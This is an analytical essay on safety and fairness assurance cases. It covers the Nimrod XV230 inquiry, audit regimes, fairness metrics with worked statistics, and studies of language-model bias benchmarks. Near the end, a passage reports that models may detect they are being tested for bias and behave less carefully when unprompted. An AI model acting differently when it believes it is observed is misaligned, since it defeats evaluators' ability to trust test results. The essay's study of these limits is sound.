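On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot air duct. The fire began in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

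The danger long predated the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors wrote the safety case, which was supposed to find such dangers. It cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

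The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces one entry in the safety case, Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct.

| Party | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Manufacturer; wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. |
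| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Customer; wrote the third phase | Gave the work to a fairly junior manager, did not read BAE's reports carefully, signed them off, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. |
| Air and ground crew at RAF Kinloss | Flew and maintained the aircraft | Took no part. Very few knew that the safety case existed. |

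In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. A duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, while the work was going on. He thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced the failure to a belief, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which is a clear example of confirmation bias. But he also blamed years of reorganisation and spending cuts at the ministry, which was trying to reduce its support costs by 20% in five years, and even a perfect format for arguments would have faced those pressures.

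Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports both safety cases and their critics. He found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In the 2017 speech, he called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, although he had also found a dozen common faults in military ones. For example, they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described aircraft as designed decades earlier rather than in their current worn condition.

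Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", shorten them, and give front-line staff a major part in writing them. He also recommended that the regulator and the armed services write and maintain them, instead of contracting them out to industry. In his *Nimrod Review* statement of December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. A new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, was set up in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

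### Would a different author have helped?

The critics make two complaints, and Nimrod illustrates both. The first is that developers write their own arguments. BAE had a contract to finish and a reason to hide the open hazards, and an author with nothing to gain would probably have disclosed them.

The other complaint applies to written arguments whoever writes them. Long documents full of diagrams can reassure readers who have not followed the reasoning. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams several yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also pointed out that a diagram whose top goal is that the aircraft is safe encourages its authors to work backwards from that conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper on the method, notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match his.

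A different author for the safety case would not have been enough to save XV230. The ministry's own project team classed H73 as tolerable, though it was responsible for the aircraft and had no obvious reason to want it unsafe. QinetiQ was the independent check, but its independence did not help because its staff did not read the reports. Outside audit therefore requires auditors who have time, competence and access, and who face some penalty for signing what they have not read.

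Haddon-Cave's remedy is also hard to reconcile with leaving everything to outsiders. Like the critics, he wanted the case taken away from the manufacturer, but he wanted the people who flew and repaired the aircraft to write part of it. Similarly, the hospital would write the triage tool's case with its nurses, rather than leaving it to the software's vendor or a consultancy. Nurses know which patients the tool tends to rank oddly on a busy night, which an auditor who visits for a week may never find out.

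Changing what the argument has to show may help more than changing who writes it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York told the Nimrod inquiry that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and mark where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe. The hospital's document would then open with a list of the ways the tool could miss a seriously ill patient, each with a control or an admission that none exists yet. An author could still leave something off the list, but collecting supporting evidence would no longer be enough. Researchers have also tested whether reviewers find faults planted in arguments, which bears on how much a second reader can help.

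### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Both sides agree that the evidence for safety cases is thin. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it weak in *Safety Cases*, although all three work at York, where much of the method originated. They warn that the method's supporters risk a "crisis of legitimacy" without better studies.

Advocates of fixed requirements treat a NASA-funded report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) as the main work on whether assurance cases are effective. The report draws on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make certification more efficient. Many of the practitioners interviewed like assurance cases, but people who have spent months on a document have a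 motive to think it was worthwhile, and the literature reviewed included very little systematic testing.

Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, tried to turn such broad claims into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a given form of argument benefits a given person more, in some specified way, than an alternative would. One might be that a GSN diagram helps regulators understand a braking system's risks better than a table of hazards does. This is progress, but the hypotheses still have to be tested. Habli and colleagues object that the formula leaves out the kind of system and the organisation around it, which may matter more than the form of the argument.

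Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed how several industries use safety cases, to see whether healthcare providers should adopt them. They too noted the lack of empirical evaluation. A review like this can compare practices and collect lessons, but cannot show how many accidents the practices prevented.

Wilkinson complains that Leveson gave too little space to a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the claim that Britain's offshore safety case rules helped companies better identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Views were mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies questioned the cost. The review is modest support for the rules, since it studied their *perceived* benefits.

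Counting accidents is unlikely to provide much better evidence. Suppose that an offshore installation has a disaster once in 1,000 years of operation, and that safety cases halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 47,000 installation-years under each regime. With 100 installations in each group, it would take 470 years. It would also have to assign installations to regimes at random, which no government is likely to allow.

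Habli and colleagues therefore suggest testing the steps by which safety cases are supposed to work. They sketch a comparison of three ways to assure airborne software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that an existing aviation standard prescribes. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see which approach best helped engineers understand how software failures lead to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. They admit that the study would be expensive and industry may not pay for it.

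The evidence for prescriptive rules is no better controlled. Leveson points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one navy with a few classes of submarine can write detailed rules much more easily than a regulator overseeing dozens of companies and platforms that are nearly all different. He also found no source for her 2011 paper's claim that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Leveson herself told the mailing list that tying national accident rates to a style of regulation is "dicey at best". She is right, and the same caution applies to comparisons between industries.

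### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to look responsible, or to keep regulators away, without changing what one does. A company can easily use an assurance case this way. It can choose its own goal claim, fill the diagram with meeting minutes as evidence, and publish a document that looks much more rigorous than a page of principles.

Something similar has happened in safety, if Leveson's experience is typical. After her 2011 paper, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began to call her. She reports that some of the American companies promoting safety cases, most of them in industries with a poor safety culture, saw the cases as a way to escape existing procedural standards and write whatever they liked. This is one person's account, but it draws on many calls.

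Wilkinson denies that industry wanted safety cases because they were convenient. Britain's offshore rules followed a public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, and complying with them was neither cheap nor easy. Both accounts may well be true, because a safety case burdens a company when a government demands it on top of other rules but benefits the company when it is offered in place of them. Most assurance cases for AI ethics are voluntary, so they are closer to the kind that companies offer in place of other rules.

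Burr and Leslie answer the charge of ethics washing by saying that a public argument is easier to challenge than a statement of principles, but their answer depends on how much the developer makes public. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could produce the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital counterexamples because DeepMind had published its premises. Most of the people who flew in the Nimrod did not know about its safety case. Leveson adds that independent experts could not examine a full safety case for an aircraft anyway, because much of the design detail is proprietary. Burr and Leslie's reply is sound for a developer that publishes its argument with enough evidence to check it, but the charge still stands against one that publishes only the diagram.

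### Audits required by law

New York City has applied the critics' alternative to hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer doesn't choose that measure, though the choice is still open to dispute.

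At first, few employers published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that it is exempt, or may not use such a tool at all.

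Enforcement did not compensate for this gap. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Leveson's warning about regulators who lack the staff and expertise to judge safety arguments evidently applies to enforcing simple published rules too.

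The law also has no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects one group half as often as another complies once it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. So the audit produces a number but has no claim to test with it. Letting the hospital write its own assurance case has dangers, but the case did commit the hospital to a threshold of five percentage points.

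The European Union's AI Act comes closer to fixed requirements. Providers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices, must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and technical documents, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. But technical standards are needed to define "appropriate", and they have taken longer than lawmakers planned. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were not ready.

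Under the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess their own compliance. Independent bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices. A provider that assesses itself against fixed requirements is still open to confirmation bias, though less so than one that also chooses the requirements.

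Britain has put more effort into building a market for independent assurance than into requiring it. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists the main obstacles as uneven quality, a shortage of skills and auditors' limited access to information about the systems. Access is the hardest of these for an auditor to overcome alone. If a vendor lets the auditor run test patients through the triage tool but refuses to show the training data, the auditor will learn how often the tool errs but not why. The vendor is often also the auditor's customer, so an auditor who insists on seeing everything may lose the next contract to a less demanding competitor.

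### When auditors disagree

Even auditors with full access and no conflict of interest would need to reach the same verdict on the same system, and a principle gives them little help in doing so. Cross, Gutmann and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the communications regulator Ofcom, faced this problem when they designed a framework for Britain's Online Safety Act in *From AI Principles to AI Assurance*. The Act requires a scheme to accredit technologies that detect terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, and the framework is meant to assess whether these technologies are accurate.

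Cross and colleagues find that turning principles into objective criteria for a third party remains difficult, even for accuracy, which is far more definite than fairness or autonomy. They give three reasons: principles are inherently subjective, each application needs its own framework, and the information that auditors gather can be unreliable. They list transparency, reliability and consistency between audits among the remaining challenges.

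Two competent auditors could correctly measure the accuracy of the same detector's flags and get very different results. Suppose a detector flags 99% of illegal images and wrongly flags 1% of legal ones. One auditor tests it on 500 images of each kind. It flags 495 illegal images and five legal ones, so 99% of its flags are right. Another auditor tests it on a million images from a real service, of which 100 are illegal. It flags 99 of those and 9,999 legal ones, so about 1% of its flags are right. Unless the scheme specifies the mix of images, a vendor can get the result it wants by choosing the auditor.

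Writing the mix into the scheme would make the verdicts consistent, but the scheme's designers would then have to explain why their test set represents actual use, much as the hospital has to in its second warrant. A single test may not suit both a private messaging platform and a public video site, partly because they carry different material. An audit can move the job of justifying the test set from the developer to the regulator, which is a real gain, but the audit still needs that justification.

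Audits can also become mere paperwork. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who complained to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors had "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. They rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military audits a decade later. A hospital's auditor could confirm that every document in the fairness case exists and is signed without examining any patient records.

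### Rules and arguments together

The standard reply to Leveson is that fixed rules fall behind technology, which was the original argument for safety cases. Wilkinson adds that such rules would have stifled innovation offshore, including innovation in safety. But this objection applies more to rules about methods than to rules about results. For example, a limit on how often a triage tool may miss seriously ill patients would not need rewriting just because the vendor changed its model.

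Tracy White, who works under a safety case regime, argued in the same mailing-list discussion as Leveson that rules also need reasons. People used to prescriptive standards, White wrote, tend to argue that a system is safe because they did *x*, *y* and *z*, without explaining why those steps are sufficient for their project. Leveson could answer that a good rule records what an industry learned from its accidents, so each company does not have to argue the point again. That answer is strong in aviation, which has decades of accidents to learn from, but weak for a kind of system that has been in use for 18 months.

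Regulators can combine prescriptive and goal-setting rules. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha and Ladbroke Grove inquiries, recommended both for offshore oil, and Wilkinson says that Britain and Australia use both. Britain's military also kept both after Nimrod. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* makes operators responsible for identifying and managing their own risks, instead of relying on prescriptive regulation alone.

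For the triage tool, a health regulator could set the requirements that a hospital is most tempted to weaken. It could define when a low ranking counts as wrong, set a minimum number of test patients from the poorest districts, and require an outsider to draw the sample. The hospital would still write the argument for everything specific to its emergency department, such as whether last year's patients resemble this year's and what nurses do when they disagree with a ranking. An auditor with access to the patient records would then try to refute the argument and publish the attempt.

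How far assurance can rely on fixed rules may depend on how familiar the system is. Habli and colleagues discuss the McDermid Square, a model from British defence guidance in which the argument and evidence must become more extensive and more independent as the problem and solution become more novel. They offer two hypotheses about aircraft. A clearer, more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software, but would reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Both are plausible but untested. If they hold, hiring tools that rank CVs in similar ways are good candidates for a fixed test, while a new kind of clinical system would also need a full argument and an outsider paid to challenge it.

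## What evidence can show that bias has been mitigated

A hospital's claim that "we have mitigated bias" is too vague for an outsider to refute, because it combines at least four claims: that the data represent the people affected, that the target variable (what the model learns to predict) is not itself biased, that error rates are close enough between groups, and that outcomes in use are equitable. A team can have excellent evidence for one of these and none for the rest.

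### Four claims and the evidence each needs

To support the claim about data, the hospital has to compare the patients in its records with the people it serves. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) ask for more than proportional representation, because a group can have its proper share of the records and still have too few patients for the model to learn from, or records that are years out of date.

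Testing a model on a dataset cannot reveal some of the gaps in that dataset. In one of the workbook's examples, a model invites patients to cervical screening if they are aged 25 to 64 and recorded as female. It never invites a transgender man who has a cervix but is recorded as male. Testing the model on the same database would not reveal the error, because nothing there marks him as eligible. The team needs a second source of information, such as clinics or transgender patients themselves.

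A model can predict its target variable accurately and still be biased if the target itself is biased. Leslie and colleagues, drawing on a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, describe a model that chose patients for extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care each patient needed. Patients from racial minorities had lower costs than equally ill patients from the majority, partly because they found it harder to take time off work or reach a clinic, so the model scored them as needing less care. It could have predicted everyone's costs perfectly and still done this. The designers needed a separate measure of illness to check whether minority patients were sicker than majority patients with the same score.

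The triage tool's target variable would be biased too if doctors had been slower to admit poorer patients to intensive care. To check, senior doctors could reread a sample of notes with the addresses removed and judge which patients had needed intensive care.

Error rates are the easiest of the four to measure, provided the team has enough patients in each group whose records were not used to build the model. But equal error rates do not guarantee equal outcomes. Suppose the tool misses 10% of seriously ill patients in each of two groups. Nurses then catch 80% of the missed patients in the first group but only 40% in the second, perhaps because patients in the second group struggle to explain in English how ill they are. That leaves 2% of seriously ill patients in the first group in danger, and 6% in the second.

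Staff can also defer too much to a system. In another of the workbook's examples, developers built a test for early Alzheimer's disease from recordings of native English speakers, mostly from one region. The test wrongly flagged people who spoke differently, and some GPs accepted its results over their own correct judgement. To support a claim about outcomes, the hospital would therefore need records of nurses' decisions and patients' recoveries. It would also need figures from a comparable department without the tool, since any gap may predate the tool.

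### Three kinds of equality that conflict

Even a team with perfect data has to decide which numbers should be equal. Three fairness metrics come up most often:

- **Equal selection rates:** the model flags the same share of each group. New York's audits of hiring software compare these rates.
- **Equal error rates:** the model misses the same share of the people in each group who have the condition, and wrongly flags the same share of those who do not.
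- **Equal predictive value:** a flag is right equally often in each group.

Each of these fairness criteria has a sensible motive. Equal selection rates matter when a model allocates a benefit, such as a job interview. An ill patient wants not to be missed, and a nurse who sees a flag wants it to mean the same thing for every patient. Equal selection rates are also the easiest to fake. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) points out that an employer could keep a biased hiring model and add a rule that shortlists one woman for every man.

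A model usually cannot satisfy all three. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have a condition. The model misses 20% of the cases in each group, and 80% of its flags are right in each group. With 1,000 people in each, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
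| Missed cases, as a share of people with the condition | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positives, as a share of people without the condition | **20%** | **5%** |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely as a healthy person in group B to get a false alarm. Better engineering cannot remove the difference while the other figures stay as they are. Let *p* be the share of a group with the condition, *m* the share of cases missed and *v* the predictive value. The model correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, and for each correct flag it produces (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the healthy share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives:

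false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs. Here it is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If the model detects any cases, the false-positive rates are then equal only if the condition is equally common in both groups or the model produces no false positives.

The team can move the inequality somewhere else. If it got the false positive rate to 10% in both groups and kept the missed-case rate at 20%, a flag would be right 89% of the time in group A and 67% of the time in group B. Nurses would then have good reason to take flags for group B less seriously.

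A dispute of this kind broke out over COMPAS, a system American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. As Kaas and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk more often. Defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true. More data would have made estimates of the two inequalities more precise, but would not have shown which one a court should tolerate.

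People have to choose the fairness metric, and the stakes differ between settings. In an emergency department, a missed case can kill someone, while a false alarm mostly makes other patients wait longer, so the hospital has a strong reason to prioritize reducing missed cases. In a courtroom, a false alarm may take away a person's freedom. The Alan Turing Institute's fairness pattern calls for a team to justify its choice of metric. The justification is much more convincing if the team writes it before seeing the results, because a team that chooses afterwards can nearly always find some metric on which its model looks fair.

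### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose a smaller hospital buys the triage tool and adopts the same five-point limit. Group A is now patients from better-off districts, and group B is patients from the poorest ones. In a test, the tool misses 40 of 400 seriously ill patients in A (10%) and 13 of 100 in B (13%). The three-point gap looks acceptable.

But the sample is small. The standard error of the gap is

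√(0.10 × 0.90/400 + 0.13 × 0.87/100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to 10 points. Because that range includes zero, the usual statistical test finds "no significant difference" between the groups. The hospital might be tempted to attach this phrase to its claim as evidence. The range also includes a gap of 10 points, however, which is twice the limit. All the hospital has learned is that its test was too small to tell, and a team that accepts "no significant difference" as proof of fairness will find it easier to pass the fewer patients it tests.

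A better rule is to accept the claim only if the whole interval lies within the limit. With 20 times as many patients and the same rates (800 missed of 8,000 in A and 260 of 2,000 in B), the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 4.6 points. The difference is now statistically significant, but the claim has good support, because the tool very probably serves poorer patients worse by less than the limit the hospital promised.

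The smaller hospital could have predicted the problem before running the test. Even if the tool had missed exactly 10% of each group, the interval would have run from about −7 to 7 points, too wide to support the claim. Adding patients from better-off districts would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of them, the interval would run from about −4 to nearly 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 patients in group B.

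At the observed rates, the hospital would need about 13 times as many patients in each group, which could take many years. Twenty similar hospitals could reach that number much sooner by pooling their results, but the interval would then describe their average, which might hide a nine-point gap at one of them.

### The financial news study

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) works through a fairness case from another field, finance. A language model labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and investment firms feed such labels into larger analyses. The concern is that the model may rate news too favourably when it comes from the regions that dominate its data, mainly the richer countries of the Global North. This could unintentionally divert money from the Global South.

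The case has eight property claims. Two concern the data, which should include news sources from both regions and a variety of viewpoints. Three concern the model: people can interpret its labels, the labels are fair and accurate across regions, and each has a confidence score. The last three concern the system's use and cover transparency documents, compliance with regulation, and engagement with analysts and regulators. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues chose FinBERT, a popular open model trained on financial text, and tried it on a public collection of Indian financial news with 8,987 items of each tone. They then used three exercises to show how a team might gather evidence.

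They began by profiling the data, which lacked key information about how its compilers had gathered it or whom it represented. Software that recognises names found 5,622 items, about a fifth of the total, that mentioned organisations or contained country-related terms.

They next measured FinBERT's performance and found that it labelled 57% of the Indian items correctly, against a published figure of 88% on its developers' data. Guessing among three equally common tones would give 33%. They also tested whether groups had equal selection rates, equal error rates and, more narrowly, equal rates of correctly identified cases. They found no significant difference but gave no group sizes or intervals, so, as with the small hospital, a reader cannot tell whether the groups were alike or the test was weak.

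The last exercise examined a single news item about new car registrations, which had fallen by 97% in a month during a coronavirus lockdown. FinBERT labelled the item positive with 100% confidence, although the correct label was negative. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues replaced the word "Europe" with the names of other regions, such as Asia and Africa, and the label stayed positive. When they moved an upbeat closing sentence about the car market to the start, the positive score fell to 0.75. When they deleted a sentence forecasting sales of 1.68 million cars, the label changed to negative. They concluded that the model had a reliability problem here rather than a fairness problem, and recorded it in a risk register.

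That conclusion is reasonable for this item but should not be extended much further. The model was already certain, and changing a single word may have too little influence to show up in a score of 100%. Swapping place names also tests only whether the model reacts to the names. The study also raised concerns about local jargon and currency. A model that misreads "lakh", the Indian term for 100,000, could pass every swap of "Europe" for "Asia" and still be unfair to Indian companies.

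News from one country can count against a claim about two regions more easily than it can support one. One of the property claims says that labels are accurate across regions, and a drop from 88% to 57% is a serious defeater. But the figures cannot show that region caused the drop, since the two datasets may also differ in writing style, subject matter and labelling standards. India also cannot represent the whole Global South. The meaning of "Indian news" is unclear too, because the item about cars describes a European market. A team would have to decide whether it cares about where a story was written or which economy it describes.

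To support the claim, a team would need news about several countries in each region, with the same people labelling all of it by the same rules. It would also have to count errors in each direction separately. A model that labels bad news as good for European firms and good news as bad for African ones could have the same accuracy in both regions and still do the harm the case was meant to rule out.

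### Data, model and use-case cards

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues want teams to take much of their evidence from documents they already keep, including model cards. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how the team processed it and which groups or places it covers. A use-case card uses a diagram format from software engineering to show who will use the system, for what purpose and in what kind of application. Their software collects test results in a log and copies them into the cards, so an assurance case can stay up to date as the system changes.

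A card's value as evidence depends on the tests behind it. For example, a data card might state that 12% of the records come from the poorest districts, but a reviewer couldn't tell from that figure whether those records are accurate. Use-case cards let a reviewer check whether a test matches the intended use. If the card names emergency nurses as the users and the test involved only consultants, the reviewer has found a defeater without using any statistics.

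The usual formats also have gaps. The model card format that Sabuncuoglu and colleagues used had no field for results by group, so they had to enter their fairness results under general performance. They designed a template that records each group, the metric, its value and a threshold. The threshold is the most useful addition because it makes the number a test of a claim that could fail. The template would be safer if it also required the number of people in each group and an uncertainty interval. Without these, a monitoring system could report the smaller hospital's three-point gap as a pass every month.

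### A fairness case for clinical decision support

*Fair by design* applies the same kind of argument to a system that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing high blood pressure. Kaas and colleagues arrange the claims by stage of the project. At the design stage, the team should be suitably diverse and the data should be of good quality. During development, the team should justify how it cleaned the data, which model it chose and how it tested it. After deployment, clinicians should have training and a clear role, and someone should be responsible for monitoring the system and deciding when to update or retire it.

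Kaas and colleagues also ask whether the system is fair to the clinicians who use it. Metrics that compare patients would not show this. Staff may have to teach themselves how the system works and watch for faults while treating patients. Evidence about these claims would be quite different from a test report. If a hospital expects clinicians to monitor the system, for instance, Kaas and colleagues want evidence that the clinicians can do so reliably and a reason why the extra work is fair, such as relief from other duties.

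The weakest parts of the example's evidence are the most instructive. The developers used 42,000 of 476,000 records from Bradford, in northern England. They kept the 20 measurements that appeared most often and checked with a clinician that these were the ones a doctor would use. They filled in missing values with the average from other patients.

Filling in missing values with the average could easily introduce bias. Suppose the average recorded body mass index (BMI) is 30, but patients in one group average 33 and often have no recorded value. Filling the gaps with 30 would make many of them look healthier than they are. Keeping only the most frequent measurements has a similar risk, since a test that poorer patients seldom receive may be the one that would have revealed their illness. Kaas and colleagues do not show that either problem occurred. They argue that the developers should justify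 their method to readers, because other ways of handling missing data would affect fairness differently.

The developers chose their models largely because others working on diabetes had used them, and took their two performance metrics from the default settings of a software package. The metrics were the share of correct predictions and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts that share for the correct predictions expected by chance. Neither compares groups of patients, so a model could score well on both and still miss far more cases in one group than in another. The argument has many sensible headings, but the one about testing contains no figure that bears on fairness between patients.

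### Do bias tests of language models predict behaviour in use?

A hospital that buys a language model may get a ready-made bias score with it. Google and Anthropic, for example, have tested models with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions designed to show whether a model relies on stereotypes. Such a score can support a hospital's fairness claim only if it predicts how the model behaves in the hospital's work.

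Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether a standard test of gender bias predicts how biased nine models are in writing tasks. The test gives a model a fragment such as "Nurse is", for each of 40 occupations, and compares the probabilities that the next word will be male or female. They then had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, and counted how often each occupation went to a man or a woman. The least biased model on the standard test was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased in these tasks. Results from one task did not predict results from another either.

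In an earlier version of the paper, which covered seven models, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size looked least biased on all three standard measures. However, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons based on the realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance.

The study by Lum and colleagues included only nine models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate one. It also covered only gender and occupation, in models that are now old. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard tests as proxies for bias in the real world. This still matters for an assurance case, because whoever cites the score has the burden of proof.

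Bias scores are no more dependable for newer models. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BBQ and another benchmark. They used 22 formats, which differed only in the layout of the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For the typical model and topic, format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on which score was used. On questions about sexual orientation, GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another, on a scale where zero means no bias. A vendor that tested only the second format could honestly report almost no bias on these questions.

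Tang and colleagues propose observing models in conversation instead. They had two copies of a model discuss a question, told one copy that it was, say, a Black physician, and counted how often it gave way to the other. Some models gave way less often when told that they were Black, older or female than when told they were white, young or male, and six such effects held across three sets of questions. This consistency is encouraging, but Tang and colleagues used only one answer format in this part of the work, so they did not test whether it persists under the changes that altered the benchmark scores. How readily a model gives way while playing a role is also very different from how it would rank a patient.

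Ordinary context can also change the results of a bias test. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked models which of several completions most people would consider typical. In their most detailed test, setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped answers in all six models by about three to nine percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant in four. This might reflect knowledge more than prejudice, since a model could accurately judge that stereotypes were more widespread in 1990. Basu and Chakraborty accept this and present their work as a stress test, not a measure of true bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) likewise argues that fill-in-the-blank tests in general make it hard to tell whether a model knows about a bias or acts on it.

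A test built around a particular use can be much more informative. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) describes 19,800 decisions by 11 models about how urgently police should respond to a call. It used 15 pairs of scenarios and varied the race, gender or religious appearance of the people involved. In six pairs, all about violence in progress, bias was close to zero in every model, and the other nine produced all the measured bias. An average over all 15 would therefore understate the bias in those nine by 40%. The hospital should expect a similar pattern, because almost any triage tool will recognise that a patient who is not breathing needs urgent care, while vague chest pain leaves more room for assumptions about who usually exaggerates.

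Even a well-designed test of a model's answers may miss differences in how the model represents users internally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that a user's gender, race and social class could affect a model's internal representation of the user's expertise, even when its answers showed no difference between groups. Directly altering that representation changed the answers. The intervention does not show that the same effect would occur in ordinary use, but it is a reason to repeat a bias test whenever the prompt or the task changes.

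Models may also detect that a test is about bias. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports 1,437 cases in which models rated two candidates for a job or a home as equal, despite an instruction to choose one. In 46% of these cases, the model mentioned demographics or discrimination. This does not prove that the models recognised a test, because questions that describe candidates by race or sex invite such remarks. But a model may be less careful when it sorts 300 applications and nothing prompts it to consider discrimination.

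If the hospital replaced its triage model with a language model, the most useful evidence would come from running its own patients' notes through the exact prompts its staff would use. The team could make copies of the notes that differ only in the patient's address and count how often the ranking changes, drawing most of the sample from borderline cases. This would detect a direct reaction to the address, but not harm from the shorter medical histories that poorer patients tend to have. The hospital would therefore still have to count missed cases among real patients, including enough from the poorest districts to test its five-point limit.

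## What evidence can show that a system is explainable

A hospital could prove that its triage tool treats poorer patients as well as everyone else and still be unable to tell a patient why she is waiting. People disagree about what makes a system explainable. Some regard explainability as a property of the model, which a short list of rules has and a neural network with a billion parameters lacks. Others think it depends on what people can do with the explanations they receive. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. An engineer can examine a model's structure alone, but finding out whether an explanation is useful requires testing it with the people who would receive it, such as nurses, patients or loan applicants.

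### Interpretability and explainability, process and outcome

The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes interpretability, the ability of developers or users to understand the inner workings of an algorithm, from explainability, the ability to communicate that knowledge to whoever is asking, as a clinician does for a patient. Statistical techniques help more with interpretability. For example, a patient may learn nothing from a decision tree that a data scientist might read easily.

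Ward and Habli (2020) use the words differently in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They use "interpretability" for the whole subject, and call a model transparent if people can understand it directly and explainable if someone can work out its reasons afterwards, often by approximation. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single decision.

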